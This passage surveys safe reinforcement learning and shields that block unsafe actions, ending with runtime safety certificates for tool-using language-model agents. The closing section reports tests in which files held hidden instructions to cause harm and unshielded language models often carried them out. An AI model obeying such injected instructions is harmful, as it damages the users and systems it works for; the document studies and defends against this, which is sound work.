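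The factor comes from a safety margin. To return a policy with no violation, the algorithm plans for a cost limit of d − Δ instead of d. The agent can meet this tighter limit by following the safest policy a fraction Δ/ζ of the time and a good policy otherwise, which lowers the reward by at most HΔ/ζ. Liu and colleagues allow half of ε for this loss, so Δ = ζε/(2H), or 0.0125 in the example. The algorithm must then learn the costs to within about Δ instead of ε. Replacing ε with Δ in the first formula gives the second, apart from a factor of 4.

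The first bound has the same order as the known minimum for learning without any constraint, so a safety limit adds little to the amount of data an agent needs if exceeding the limit slightly is acceptable. The second bound matches a lower bound for agents that can start a simulator in any state, so learning from ordinary runs is no harder in this respect.

The algorithm updates its transition model less and less often, recalculating it only when the number of times it has tried some action in a particular state and at a particular step has doubled. An action tried a million times in the same state and at the same step triggers only about 20 updates. This keeps the model's errors from becoming correlated with the policies based on it, which makes the tighter bounds possible.

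"No violation" in the second row applies only to the policy the algorithm returns after training. During training, the algorithm is optimistic about both costs and rewards and makes no pessimistic check, so early episodes can exceed the limit. The returned policy picks one of the K training policies at random, so its expected cost is their average, and cautious episodes again offset dangerous ones. An agent that uses it may run one of the early, dangerous policies.

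### Safety in every training episode

Li and colleagues prove the stronger result that, with high probability, every policy the agent executes during training keeps its expected costs within their limits. Their algorithm also handles several goals at once, such as speed and low energy use.

With several goals there is usually no single best policy, so the algorithm looks for a safe policy that is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other safe policy does better on one goal without doing worse on another. Designers give each goal a weight, and the algorithm roughly minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best value a safe policy could achieve for each goal. It also has to learn these best values, so with three goals it makes four runs per episode, one with its main policy and one for each goal. The safety guarantee covers all four runs.

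A second version explores once, without knowing the weights. Designers can then choose any weights, and the algorithm computes a safe policy from the stored data. This is useful if the designers expect to change their priorities.

Both versions require a baseline policy that is strictly within every limit and whose exact expected costs are known. Li and colleagues suggest that a cautious rule-based controller could provide the baseline for a self-driving car. The smaller the gap between the baseline's expected cost and the limit, the less often an unknown policy can be tested at first. If the detour had a risk of 0.04 instead of zero, the robot could start by testing an unknown policy in only one episode in 96, instead of one in 20. Their bound on the lost reward contains the inverse square of this gap and shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. Halving the gap can therefore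 multiply the number of episodes needed to reach the same bound by 16.

If the agent knows a safe baseline but not its costs, it can estimate them cautiously and keep the same guarantee. If it knows neither, it has to find a baseline first. Some early episodes may be unsafe, but the total violation stays below a constant however long training continues.

The proof assumes the transition probabilities and average costs don't change. If forklifts start crossing the detour, the baseline may no longer be safe, and using it more often would then add to the risk.

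### Recent experiments and when they count violations

A low safety cost after training does not show that training was safe. Several recent methods use similar simulated robots, but their safety claims apply to different stages.

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* applies its cost limit to every training episode. The agent draws a finite number of models from its current beliefs about the dynamics and looks for one policy that meets a tightened version of the limit in all of them. As with Fulton and Platzer's candidate models, the policy is safe in reality if at least one of the models is close enough to the true dynamics. The agent maximises reward subject to collecting a minimum amount of information, so it explores only when the most rewarding policy wouldn't provide enough.

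The theory can require a huge number of models. To have at least one good model with probability 1 − δ, the agent needs about

ln(1/δ) × exp(n(B²/2 + φ))

models, if this number is large. Here n is the number of state variables, B limits how wrong the initial model can be, and φ grows as the required accuracy increases. With δ = 0.05 and B = φ = 1, two state variables need about 60 models, and ten need almost ten million. The paper finds that far fewer are enough in practice, and reports safe learning in simulations and on real robots. An agent that uses fewer models than the theorem requires loses the formal guarantee.

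Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, evaluate only the trained policy. They assume training happens in a simulator or another controlled setting where violations do no harm. They test on Safety Gymnasium, a widely used set of simulated robot tasks with separate scores for reward and cost. Earlier work often allowed a total cost of 25 in these tasks, but Wagner and colleagues aim for zero because they think no number of serious accidents is acceptable.

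When the limit is zero, CPO can learn to avoid a risky situation instead of learning to act safely in it. Suppose the agent must go through a doorway to reach a reward, and can act safely or unsafely once inside. CPO can reduce the risk by making the agent enter less often. If the agent enters 20% of the time at the start, its reward may never rise above 20% of what a safe policy could earn.

SB-TRPO instead requires each update to achieve only a fraction β of the largest cost reduction available nearby, which leaves room to improve reward. Suppose the best step for safety would lower the cost by 2, the best step for reward would raise the cost by 1, and β = 0.7. The update must lower the cost by 1.4, so it combines 80% of the safety step with 20% of the reward step. In finite MDPs, exact updates like this eventually reach the lowest possible cost and, if β is below 1, the highest reward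 available at that cost. On Safety Gymnasium, Wagner and colleagues report high safety and strong task performance, but the agent can have many accidents before it reaches that level.

Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov (2025), in *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning*, count violations during and after training. Their agent, SPOWL, learns a world model, a neural network that predicts future states, rewards and costs. It also trains a cautious policy with a low cost limit of 0.1. At each step, it simulates many action sequences and looks for ones with at least as much reward as the policy's own suggestions, on average, and no more cost. It takes the planned action only if it estimates that the long-term reward and cost will be at least as good as with the policy's action. Otherwise it follows the policy.

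This comparison protects the agent from some bad plans, but both options depend on the same learned estimates. Latyshev and colleagues report almost no violations across a range of Safety Gymnasium tasks. They measure safety during training by the average cost per step since training began. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, an average of 0.001 over a million steps would still mean 1,000 unsafe steps, most of which could have happened early in training.

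In *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees*, Hao, Liu and Xu (2026) measure risk by how soon a violation would occur. In the simplest form of their measure, a violation N steps away has a risk of γ^N. With γ = 0.99, that is about 0.90 for a violation 10 steps away and 0.37 for one 100 steps away. When the best steps for reward and safety conflict, the algorithm removes the part of each that works against the other. With exact gradients and small enough steps, every such update increases reward and reduces risk.

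An update that reduces risk can still leave it too high, so this doesn't ensure that training stays within a limit. The published results for an emergency-braking problem are for the learned policy, which stayed safe from every starting state tested and performed on average 1.05% below the optimum.

### A rule that wrong estimates can't break

An agent can guarantee that it will obey some rules no matter how inaccurate its probability estimates are. Křetínský, Pérez and Raskin (2018), in *Learning-Based Mean-Payoff Optimization in an Unknown MDP under Omega-Regular Constraints*, study an agent that must obey a temporal-logic rule, such as "always eventually return to the charger", while it learns to maximise its mean payoff, the long-run average reward per step. The agent knows which states can follow each action and a lower bound on their probabilities. It must learn the actual probabilities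 and the rewards.

If a rule only forbids certain states, designers can remove every action that might lead to those states and let the agent learn with the remaining actions. This doesn't work for the charger rule, because no single action breaks it. The robot breaks it only by putting off its next visit to the charger forever, so it has to regularly try to reach the charger while it learns.

Suppose each delivery earns 1 and each attempt to reach the charger earns nothing and may fail. The robot first tries its options often enough to estimate their rewards and probabilities. It then repeats a cycle of 99 deliveries and one charging attempt. The attempts reduce its reward by 1%, and with probability 1 it reaches the charger again and again. If the early data were misleading, the robot may choose poor deliveries, but it still follows the rule.

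Křetínský and colleagues prove two versions of this result for parts of a model in which the agent can get from any state to any other. An agent with finite memory can satisfy the rule with probability 1, and one with unlimited memory can satisfy it in every possible run if the rule allows this. In both cases, the designers can choose how close the agent's mean payoff comes to the best, and with what probability.

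The robot can therefore revise its probabilities without losing the guarantee, as long as they stay above the lower bound. If it discovers a new outcome, however, it can't keep the guarantee without adding that outcome to the model. For example, if the charger's door can jam permanently and the model doesn't include this, the robot may keep making deliveries and trying the door until its battery runs out.

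## Shields that block unsafe actions: from 2018

A shield checks each action just before the agent executes it, and blocks or replaces those that are too dangerous. Unlike the learning methods of the previous section, which build the safety limit into training, a shield is a separate component, much like a predictive safety filter. It therefore works with any agent, including a neural network that nobody can analyse.

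### The classical shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues applied shields to learning agents in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which appeared at a conference in 2018. Their shields enforce a hard rule, which the designers supply along with a simplified model of which states can follow each action. The model needs no probabilities because the rule forbids accidents however unlikely they are.

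If the rule forbids certain states, a program can compute the shield in three steps:

1. It starts with the set of all states that are not unsafe.
2. It removes every state in which each available action might lead out of the set.
3. It repeats the second step until the set stops shrinking.

The shield then allows an action only if all its possible outcomes lie in the remaining set. For example, a wet ramp above a stairwell is not itself an unsafe state, but if the robot might slide down no matter which action it takes there, the second step removes the ramp from the set. The shield therefore stops the robot from driving onto the ramp.

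Checking one action at a time is enough to keep the agent inside the set, because every allowed action leads to a state in the set and every state in the set has at least one allowed action. The shield also never blocks an action unnecessarily. Outside the set, no policy can rule out an accident, so any policy that takes a blocked action breaks the hard rule.

A shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before each choice or check the choice afterwards and replace it if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues found in their tests that shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones and usually learned better. They considered the method's main drawback to be that it needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

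### Allowing some risk

A hard rule can block almost all of an agent's choices. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Macák and colleagues (2026) tested a classical shield on a slippery corridor with a pit, and it allowed just 2% of the choices of an agent that optimized only for reward.

The simplest way to relax the rule is to block only actions whose risk exceeds the limit. With p = 0.10 and a limit of 0.05, this shield forbids the shortcut, so the delivery robot earns 4 per trip instead of the 7 it would earn with the best randomised policy. The difference is largest when p is just above the limit. If a model update raises p from 0.05 to 0.06, the robot's reward under the shield drops from 10 to 4, while the best randomised policy still earns 9.

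Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues proposed a relative rule in 2020. Their shield compares an action's risk with the lowest risk the agent could achieve from the same state. It allows the action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ lowest achievable risk

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose, and the calculation assumes that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. This works when some risk is unavoidable. But the robot's detour has no risk, so the right-hand side is zero and the shield blocks the shortcut for every δ above zero. An additive version instead allows an action if its risk is at most a fixed amount above the lowest achievable risk.

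Computing such a shield for every state can take too long in a large model. *Online shielding* instead evaluates actions during operation, looking only a fixed number of steps ahead. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) introduced the approach, and *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied it to learning agents. With four actions, two outcomes per action and a lookahead of five steps, there are at most 8⁵, or 32,768, possible futures to evaluate, however large the building is.

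Online shielding also suits agents whose models change, because each check can use the latest probabilities. But like any planner with a short horizon, the shield can miss a danger just beyond its lookahead.

### Two acceptable actions that break the limit together

Heck and colleagues give an example in which a shield allows every action and the agent still exceeds its risk limit of 20%. The agent makes two choices, each between a safe action and one that adds a 10% chance of disaster, and then faces another, unavoidable 10% chance.

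| First choice | Second choice | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0.10 |
| Risky | Safe | 0.19 |
| Safe | Risky | 0.19 |
| Risky | Risky | 0.271 |

At the first choice, the risky action has a risk of 0.19 if the agent is careful afterwards, so it appears to be within the limit. At the second choice, the risky action again has a risk of 0.19, measured from that point. A shield that checks each action separately therefore allows both. The relative rule with δ = 0.5 also wrongly allows both, because half of 0.19 is less than the unavoidable risk of 0.10.

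A correct shield has to record the first choice and allow the second risky action only if that choice was careful. Checking the probabilities with which the agent chooses, not just the resulting action, also helps. Such a shield can let the delivery robot toss its coin at p = 0.10 and earn 7.

### Why no shield is both safe and fully permissive

A classical shield makes every agent safe and never interferes with an agent that is already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always have both properties when the risk limit is strictly between 0 and 1.

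The delivery robot is enough to show why. Suppose a dispatcher sends it to the east or the west wing with equal probability, and each wing has a detour and a shortcut with p = 0.10. The limit is 0.05. There are three policies to consider:

- Taking the shortcut only in the east has a risk of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05, so it is safe.
- Taking the shortcut only in the west also has a risk of 0.05.
- Taking the shortcut in both wings has a risk of 0.10, which is unsafe.

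If the robot arrives in the east and chooses the shortcut, a shield that blocks it interferes with the first policy, which is safe. If the shield allows the shortcut there, it must block the one in the west to rule out the third policy. But that interferes with the second policy, which is also safe. So the shield can't have both properties.

(The published proof uses a limit of 0.5 and two actions that are certain to end in disaster, then extends the result to every other limit. The model needs only five states and has no loops.)

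A single run reveals only one branch of the agent's behaviour. Seeing what the robot does in the east does not show what it would have done in the west, yet the risk limit applies to the average over both. The theorem therefore does not affect designers who can read the whole policy, because they can calculate its total risk directly with a model checker.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

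Since a shield can't observe the other branches, it needs an assumption about them. An *optimistic shield* calculates as if the agent would behave as safely as possible everywhere else. It keeps a running total of incurred risk:

Σ P(history up to step k) × [lowest risk after the choice at step k − lowest risk before it]

The shield allows a choice as long as the total added risk stays within the limit minus the lowest risk achievable at the start. In the example with two choices, this leaves 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. A risky first action adds 0.09. The agent reaches the second choice with probability 0.9, so another risky action would add 0.081. The shield blocks it because the total would be 0.171.

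A *pessimistic shield* calculates risk as if the agent would behave as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It allows only the safest actions until the agent has brought the worst possible risk down to the limit. In the same example, the worst possible risk starts at 0.271, so the shield blocks the risky action if the agent chooses it first. A safe first action lowers the worst possible risk to 0.19, and the agent can then take the risky action.

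Both shields work in that example, but they allow different routes in the two wings. In each wing, the optimistic shield calculates an incurred risk of 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 and allows the shortcut, while the pessimistic shield allows only the detour. Under the optimistic shield, each branch can use up the whole risk budget. A planner that divides the budget among the possible next states would prevent this.

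A *saturated shield* is a safe shield that would become unsafe if it allowed any additional policy. For the two wings, one such shield allows the shortcut only in the east, and another allows it only in the west. Others in between allow the shortcut with probability up to q in the east and up to 1 − q in the west.

| Shield | Shortcut in the east | Shortcut in the west | Highest risk | Highest expected reward |
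|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Blocked | Blocked | 0 | 4 |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0 | 4 |
| Saturated, with q = 1 | Allowed | Blocked | 0.05 | 7 |
| Optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | 0.10 | 10 |

Heck and colleagues prove that the optimistic shield allows every safe policy and that the pessimistic shield makes every policy safe. They also prove that a saturated shield always exists, but they have no general algorithm for computing one directly.

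### Building a shield from the agent's own choices

The program approaches a saturated shield step by step. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then reads a log of choices that an agent has made or tried to make. For each choice, it calculates the highest risk that any policy could have if the shield also allowed that choice, and it adds the choice only if this risk is within the limit. The shield is safe at every stage, and its decisions about the logged choices agree with those of some saturated shield.

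The order of the log can affect the expected reward. If the robot first requests the shortcut in the east, the program allows it there and must refuse it in the west. If the western shortcut earned 20 instead of 10, the expected reward would then be 7, whereas allowing the shortcut in the west instead would give 12.

The same procedure can run while the agent operates. The shield blocks a new choice the first time the agent proposes it. After the run, the program adds the choice if doing so is safe, and the agent can use it from the next run on.

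The program waits until the end of the run to add choices because adding them immediately would be unsafe. On its first day, the robot would request the shortcut in whichever wing it reached, and the program would calculate that allowing this one shortcut keeps the risk at 0.05. The robot would therefore get its shortcut in either wing, and the risk would be 0.10, even though each shield would be safe by itself. Replacing a shield in the middle of a run, for instance after a model update, can cause the same problem.

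### How the new shields performed

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on the slippery corridor, a battery management problem and two drone delivery tasks, with up to about 87,000 states. The agents were greedy, timid or random. The table gives the results for the greedy agent on the smaller drone task, where the risk limit was 0.2 and the agent's own risk was 0.24.

| Shield | Risk with the shield | Share of choices allowed |
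|---|---|---|
| Classical | 0 | 21% |
| Pessimistic | 0 | 21% |
| Built during operation | 0.160 | 54% |
| Built from a log | 0.200 | 66% |
| Built from a log, without memory | 0.054 | 24% |
| Additive rule | 0.240 | 100% |
| Optimistic | 0.242 | 100% |

The shields that track the agent's history used most of the allowed risk without exceeding the limit. The optimistic shield did much worse under stricter limits. With a limit of 0.01 on the same task, the agent's risk was 0.161. The relative rule behaved the same as the classical shield in all four environments, because every environment had a way to avoid all risk.

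Memory can also be a disadvantage. A random agent rarely repeats a history, so on the smaller drone task the program learned almost nothing it could reuse. After a million steps, the shield with memory still allowed only 72% of the random agent's choices at a limit of 0.2, the same as the classical shield, while the one without memory allowed 81%.

The calculations were fast enough for many uses. The shield built during operation handled at least 700 choices per second in the main tests, but about 300 when the runs on the smaller drone task were four times as long. The tests measured how many choices each shield allowed, not how much reward the agents earned, and allowing more choices helps an agent little if the added choices are unrewarding.

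### When the agent misperceives its state

These shields also require the agent's current state. Suppose the robot's camera can't distinguish a dry floor, where p = 0.02, from a wet one, where p = 0.10. A classical shield can stay safe by allowing only actions that are safe in every state consistent with the observations. A probabilistic shield can use the robot's belief instead. If there is a 20% chance that the floor is wet, the shortcut has a risk of 0.036, which is within the limit of 0.05. At a 50% chance, the risk is 0.06, so the shield should block the shortcut.

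The belief depends on the camera's assumed error rate, so if that rate is wrong, the shield can be unsafe even if both values of p are correct. Carr and colleagues, among others, have developed shields for partially observable MDPs.

### Adapting to changed traffic

The shields described so far use a fixed model. If p rises from 0.10 to 0.12, allowing the shortcut in just one wing has a risk of 0.06, so the shield has to block a shortcut it allowed earlier.

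Pranger, Bloem and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty*, regularly recompute the shield from recent data. Their shields supervise traffic lights and minimise a weighted sum of two long-run average penalties, one for unbalanced queues and one for overriding the controller, so they don't guarantee a safety probability.

The model keeps a count for each possible outcome of each action in each state. After every observation, the program multiplies all the counts for that state and action by a factor λ below 1, then adds 1 to the count for the observed outcome. Old data therefore gradually lose influence, much as they would with a sliding window.

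The right λ depends on how rare the important events are. In the traffic tests λ was 0.3, which makes the latest observation count for about 70% of the estimate. For the delivery robot, this would raise the estimate of p to at least 0.7 after any fall and lower it to less than one in 100,000 after ten safe trips. Estimating rare falls requires a λ much closer to 1. A λ of 0.999, for example, bases the estimate on roughly the last 1,000 trips, but the robot then reacts more slowly to changes such as a newly waxed floor.

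The model can also grow. At first it represents at most three waiting cars on each road and treats longer queues as queues of three. When the monitor observes a longer queue, the next version of the model includes that length.

In one simulation, the share of cars arriving from one direction rose to 65% after 500 seconds, and the program replaced the shield every 500 seconds after a short initial period. In another, a closed road in Helsinki sent traffic through side streets, and six junctions had shields. In both, the shields reduced waiting times by orders of magnitude compared with a controller that didn't adapt. Computing a shield took 0.2 seconds for queues of up to 10 cars and 15 seconds for queues of up to 30.

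### Learning the probabilities behind a shield

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) returns to limiting the probability of an accident. The agent knows which states can follow each action but not how likely each one is. It learns these probabilities while learning a policy that earns reward, and by default it recomputes its shield every 1,000 episodes.

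The shield looks a fixed number of steps ahead, 100 by default. It allows any action that leaves the agent with at least a 0.95 probability of being able to avoid an accident over those steps. If no action meets this threshold, it allows those whose probability is within 0.01 of the safest action's.

They compare three ways to estimate the probabilities:

- **A point estimate** is close to the observed frequency but starts with some imaginary observations of each outcome, so that a few early trips don't settle the matter.
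- **Hoeffding intervals** split their error probability among the transitions but not among the successive updates, so the stated confidence does not cover the whole series of shields.
- **The adjustable intervals of Suilen and colleagues** need less data but have no guaranteed confidence. They are the default.

An interval leaves the shield with a choice of which end to use. Suppose the risk of an action lies between 10% and 30%, and the limit is 20%. A robust shield uses 30% and blocks the action, while an optimistic one uses 10% and allows it. ("Optimistic" here refers to the unknown probabilities. For the shields of Heck and colleagues, it refers to the agent's unknown behaviour.)

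### How a cautious shield prevents its own correction

A robust shield can block an action because the action is dangerous or because the agent has hardly tried it. In the second case, more data would show that the action is safe, but the shield prevents the agent from collecting that data.

Suppose the shortcut's true p is 0.02, and the robot starts with nine imaginary trips of each kind, as in the published settings for point estimates. The first estimate of p is 0.5, so the shield blocks the shortcut. The estimate would fall below 0.05 after about 270 real trips by the shortcut, but a robot that always follows its shield never takes the shortcut.

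Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield when it explores. On 5% of steps, it picks at random from all available actions. The delivery robot would then take the blocked shortcut on 2.5% of its trips and need about 10,800 trips to collect the data, falling five or six times. With Hoeffding intervals at the published confidence of 90%, it would need about 2,050 shortcut trips, or 82,000 trips in all.

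An optimistic shield collects data sooner but can allow too many unsafe actions. If p is really 0.10, the lower end of the Hoeffding interval stays below 0.05 for about 740 shortcut trips, which would include about 74 falls.

In the experiments, agents that explored only within the shield usually settled on the first acceptable route. This did little harm in some environments, but in two others it kept agents from finding better routes, one past a predator and one around a gravity well.

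Greater caution about the probabilities did not always make policies safer. In an aircraft collision problem, the agent first found an imperfect route and used it often, so the interval for that route's probabilities became narrow. The robust shield then favored this route over less familiar ones, even if one of them was safer.

### Violations, reward and the timing of updates

Brorholt and colleagues ran each configuration 100 times. In most environments, the adaptive shield had about as many violations during training as a shield computed from the true probabilities. The unshielded agent generally had more, even though it was penalized for each one. Around the gravity well, the unshielded agent earned an average reward of 30.35 with its final policy, but 99.2% of its episodes were unsafe. The agent whose shield used the true probabilities earned 19.86, and 4.5% of its episodes were unsafe.

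The adaptive shield's results depended on how often it changed. Each cell below gives the final policy's average reward, followed by its share of unsafe episodes.

| Environment | Update every 250 episodes | Every 1,000 episodes | Every 2,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.72; 7.0% |
| Predator | −10.74; 9.7% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 57.05; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
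| Crossroads | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% | 5.12; 0.0% |
| Gravity well | −2.32; 0.0% | 8.27; 3.9% | 12.92; 8.2% |

Frequent shield updates led to the highest reward in the environment with sinkholes and the lowest in those with the predator and the gravity well. One likely reason is that a new shield changes which actions work, so the agent has to relearn part of its task. In three environments, the reward dropped after the first update and then recovered.

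Several final policies were unsafe in more than 5% of episodes, even though the shield used a threshold of 0.95. In the aircraft problem, the shield mostly applied its rule for states where no action meets the threshold, and this rule sets no upper limit on risk.

### Why a longer lookahead isn't enough

Some of the excess risk came from too short a lookahead. In the crossroads environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that becomes dangerous over 100 steps. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, it took the dangerous road, and 40.1% of its episodes were unsafe. With 100 steps or more, it took the safe road every time. Near the gravity well, increasing the lookahead from 6 to 200 steps reduced unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but also reduced the reward from 24.61 to 1.24.

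The shield also has no memory, so however far ahead it looks, it ignores risk the agent has already taken, much like a planner that starts every trip with a fresh risk limit. If the delivery robot makes 20 trips a day at p = 0.04, even a shield that looks ahead over the whole day allows the shortcut every time, because the robot could always take the detour on the remaining trips, and the total risk reaches about 56%.

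The optimistic shield of Heck and colleagues would block the second shortcut, because the incurred risk would rise to about 0.078. Brorholt and colleagues chose a shield without memory to keep the computation manageable, and note that their procedure could use other shields. A shield with memory would still need reliable upper bounds on the probabilities, and would have to recalculate the risk of everything it allows whenever those bounds change.

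## Tool-using AI agents: certificates from logged actions

A shield needs a list of states and an estimate of what each action does in each state. Engineers can usually list the states for a robot, but this is harder for an agent that uses a large language model to operate software tools. The language model reads a task in plain language, calls a tool to open a file or send an email, and uses the result to choose the next call, until it finishes the task.

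Some tool calls, such as deleting a database or sending a payment, can't be undone, so the shield has to check them before they run. The agent's state is the whole transcript of prompts, calls and results, which grows with every call and rarely repeats. Developers also replace the language model every few months, so a safety argument based on one model's behavior soon goes out of date.

Replacing the language model is different from updating the transition model, which describes how the files, mail servers and permissions respond to a call. A new language model may make different calls, but each call still has the same effect. Similarly, installing a new planner in the delivery robot may change which moves it makes, but it doesn't change the effect of each move the way waxing the floor would.

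### Reducing a transcript to a few facts

*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) presents a shield that can be built without knowing how the language model works. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no questions about the environment, such as whether the agent has write permission, is in a protected folder or has already made an irreversible call. The answers together form the abstract state, so four questions give at most 16 states, however long the transcript is. The actions are types of tool call, which engineers can divide by their arguments so that deleting a temporary file and deleting a customer database count as different actions.

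An extra action, HALT, hands the task to a person and ends the run. The shield permits it in every state, so the agent always has a safe choice. This assumes that stopping never does harm. An agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable, and the method doesn't account for states like that.

Blocking calls can't enforce every rule. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, gives the example "every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation". The shield can't take a payment back if the confirmation never comes, and blocking the payment would interfere with agents that do confirm. Baheri and Wei require that the agent never reach an unsafe state during the task, which a shield can enforce by blocking the call that would cause the harm.

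### One certificate for every language model

Suppose first that the transition probabilities are known. Let V_k(s) be the highest risk over the next k calls that any agent behind the shield could have from state s. It is 1 in unsafe states and 0 after HALT, and V₀ is 0 in all other states. Otherwise,

V_k(s) = max_a Σ P(s′ | s,a) V_{k−1}(s′)

where the maximum covers the calls the shield permits in s. The robust planners of the 2000s assumed an agent that chose the best action available. This recursion instead assumes that the agent always makes the most dangerous call it can. A real language model may choose at random or react to anything in the transcript, but its risk is an average over permitted calls, so it can't be higher than the maximum. The formula doesn't depend on the language model, so developers can install a new one without repeating the calculation.

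Since the probabilities are in fact unknown, Baheri and Wei estimate them from logs, put an L1 ball around each estimated row, and take the maximum over the rows in the ball as well:

V̄_k(s) = max_a max_{q ∈ C(s,a)} Σ q(s′) V̄_{k−1}(s′)

Here C(s,a) is the part of the ball restricted to outcomes on a list the engineers supply. With probability at least 1 − δ over the logs, V̄_T at the starting state bounds the risk of every agent behind the shield on a task of T calls.

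If this bound is above the risk limit, a program forbids calls one at a time, giving priority to those that reduce the risk a lot when forbidden and that a competent agent rarely needs. It always finds a shield within the limit, because permitting only HALT brings the risk to zero. Choosing the shield from the same logs doesn't weaken the certificate, because whether the balls contain the true rows doesn't depend on which calls the shield permits.

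### Why the number of samples is fixed in advance

An agent's own choices can bias its logs. If it retries a tool until the tool works and then never uses it again, its log always ends in a success. For a tool that fails 10% of the time, the failure rate in such a log averages only about 5%.

Baheri and Wei therefore choose a sample size for each state and action before looking at the logs. They use exactly that many results, starting with the first, and discard the rest. If the logs contain too few results, the recursion allows any probability for each listed outcome. Baheri and Wei recommend a confidence sequence or separate data if engineers have already examined the logs.

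The L1 ball gives a loose bound on the probability of rare harm. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and none of the first 10,000 uses did harm. With δ = 0.05 and no other uncertain rows, the ball still allows a harm probability of 0.0136. If the agent can repeat the call ten times, the certified risk is about 13%. A shield with a 5% limit would have to forbid the call, unless the abstract state recorded how often the agent had used it.

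In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) use exact binomial intervals, which would put the harm probability below 0.0004 here. But they can sample each state and action in a simulator, while Baheri and Wei have only the actions the agent happened to take.

### Checking the bound on a grid

The first test used a 7-by-7 grid, where each cell was an abstract state, moves slipped 16% of the time and the central 3-by-3 block was unsafe. From 12,000 logged runs, the program built a shield with a certified risk of 0.072 over 16 steps, below the limit of 0.10. The true probabilities were known, so Baheri and Wei could also calculate the exact worst-case risk, 0.009. An adversary making the most dangerous permitted moves reached the unsafe block in about 1% of 40,000 runs.

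The certificate was therefore valid but eight times too high. More data narrowed the gap for the same shield, lowering the certified risk from 0.189 with 3,000 logged runs to 0.023 with 120,000. Baheri and Wei also built new shields from 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes, and the true risk never exceeded the certificate or the limit.

Discarding surplus samples made the shield more restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of state-action pairs, compared with 25.5% if it could have used all the data.

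### A hazard missing from the logs

In the second test, an agent had to get confirmation and then change a file in a protected folder. It could do harm in two ways, one of which was to gain write permission before it had confirmation and then write or delete. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a careful agent that never did harm in either way. Baheri and Wei built five shields from these logs and tested each against an adversary.

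| Method | Certified risk | Adversary causes harm | State-action pairs forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat estimates as exact | 0 | Always | 0% |
| Certify only the logged agent | 0, for that agent | Always | 0% |
| Forbid pairs seen fewer than 10 times | None given | Never | 80.2% |
| Bayesian 95% sets | 0 | Never | 8.3% |
| Robust recursion | 0 | Never | 4.2% |

The first method gave the hazards zero probability because they had never happened. The second certificate was correct for the careful agent but useless for any other, including the agent developers would have after replacing the language model. The robust shield treated untried calls as potentially harmful, yet it had to forbid only about four of the 96 pairs, and a competent agent still completed 99% of its tasks.

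A shield can therefore block a hazard that the logs don't contain, but only if the engineers know the hazard is possible. With 4,000 samples, the worst case in an L1 ball around a row with a harmful outcome gives that outcome a probability of at least 2%. The certified risk of zero probably comes more from the engineers' lists of possible outcomes than from the estimated probabilities, and the grid was the better test of the statistics.

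### Seven controllers behind the same shield

Baheri and Wei then tested the same shield with different agents. They used a scripted agent and three Qwen2.5 language models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, running each model at two randomness settings. Each of these seven controllers made 150 runs, and in 39 of the 150, a file contained a hidden instruction to do something harmful. When the shield blocked a call, the language model could try again, but the run ended after four blocked calls in a row.

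None of the seven caused harm in any of the 1,050 shielded runs. The table shows five of them.

| Controller | Unsafe runs without the shield | Success without the shield | Success with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 billion parameters, no randomness | 70.7% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 billion, no randomness | 78.7% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7 billion, no randomness | 20.7% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
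| 7 billion, more randomness | 21.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

Without randomness, the largest language model was unsafe only when it encountered a hidden instruction, and it then caused harm in 31 of 39 runs. The shield blocked the harmful call in all 39.

The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded more often with the shield. It tended to change its permissions too early, and when the shield blocked this, it went back for the confirmation it had skipped. Ray points out that blocking a call changes what an agent proposes next, so runs without a shield may not show how well the agent will work with one. The certificate isn't affected, because it covers every possible reaction, but developers should test task success again after each replacement.

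Zero unsafe runs in 150 is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 2% for each controller, at 95% confidence. The language models were also small. If the assumptions hold, a more capable model couldn't exceed the certified risk, because the recursion is already computed for the worst permitted calls. But it might cause a kind of harm that the chosen facts don't record.

### Facts that leave something out

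The certificate requires the abstract state and the call to contain everything in the transcript that affects the result. Suppose one fact in the abstract state is "the agent has confirmation". In one run the user has confirmed a change to the file the agent is about to edit, and in another, a change to a different file. Both runs are in the same abstract state, but the same edit is authorised in the first and harmful in the second.

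Baheri and Wei test for such gaps by checking whether the result of a call also depends on the previous abstract state. They found no dependence in any row with enough data to test, 160 on the grid and 15 in the file system. When they deleted the fact about confirmation, 4 of 7 testable rows showed a dependence, so the test can detect a missing fact.

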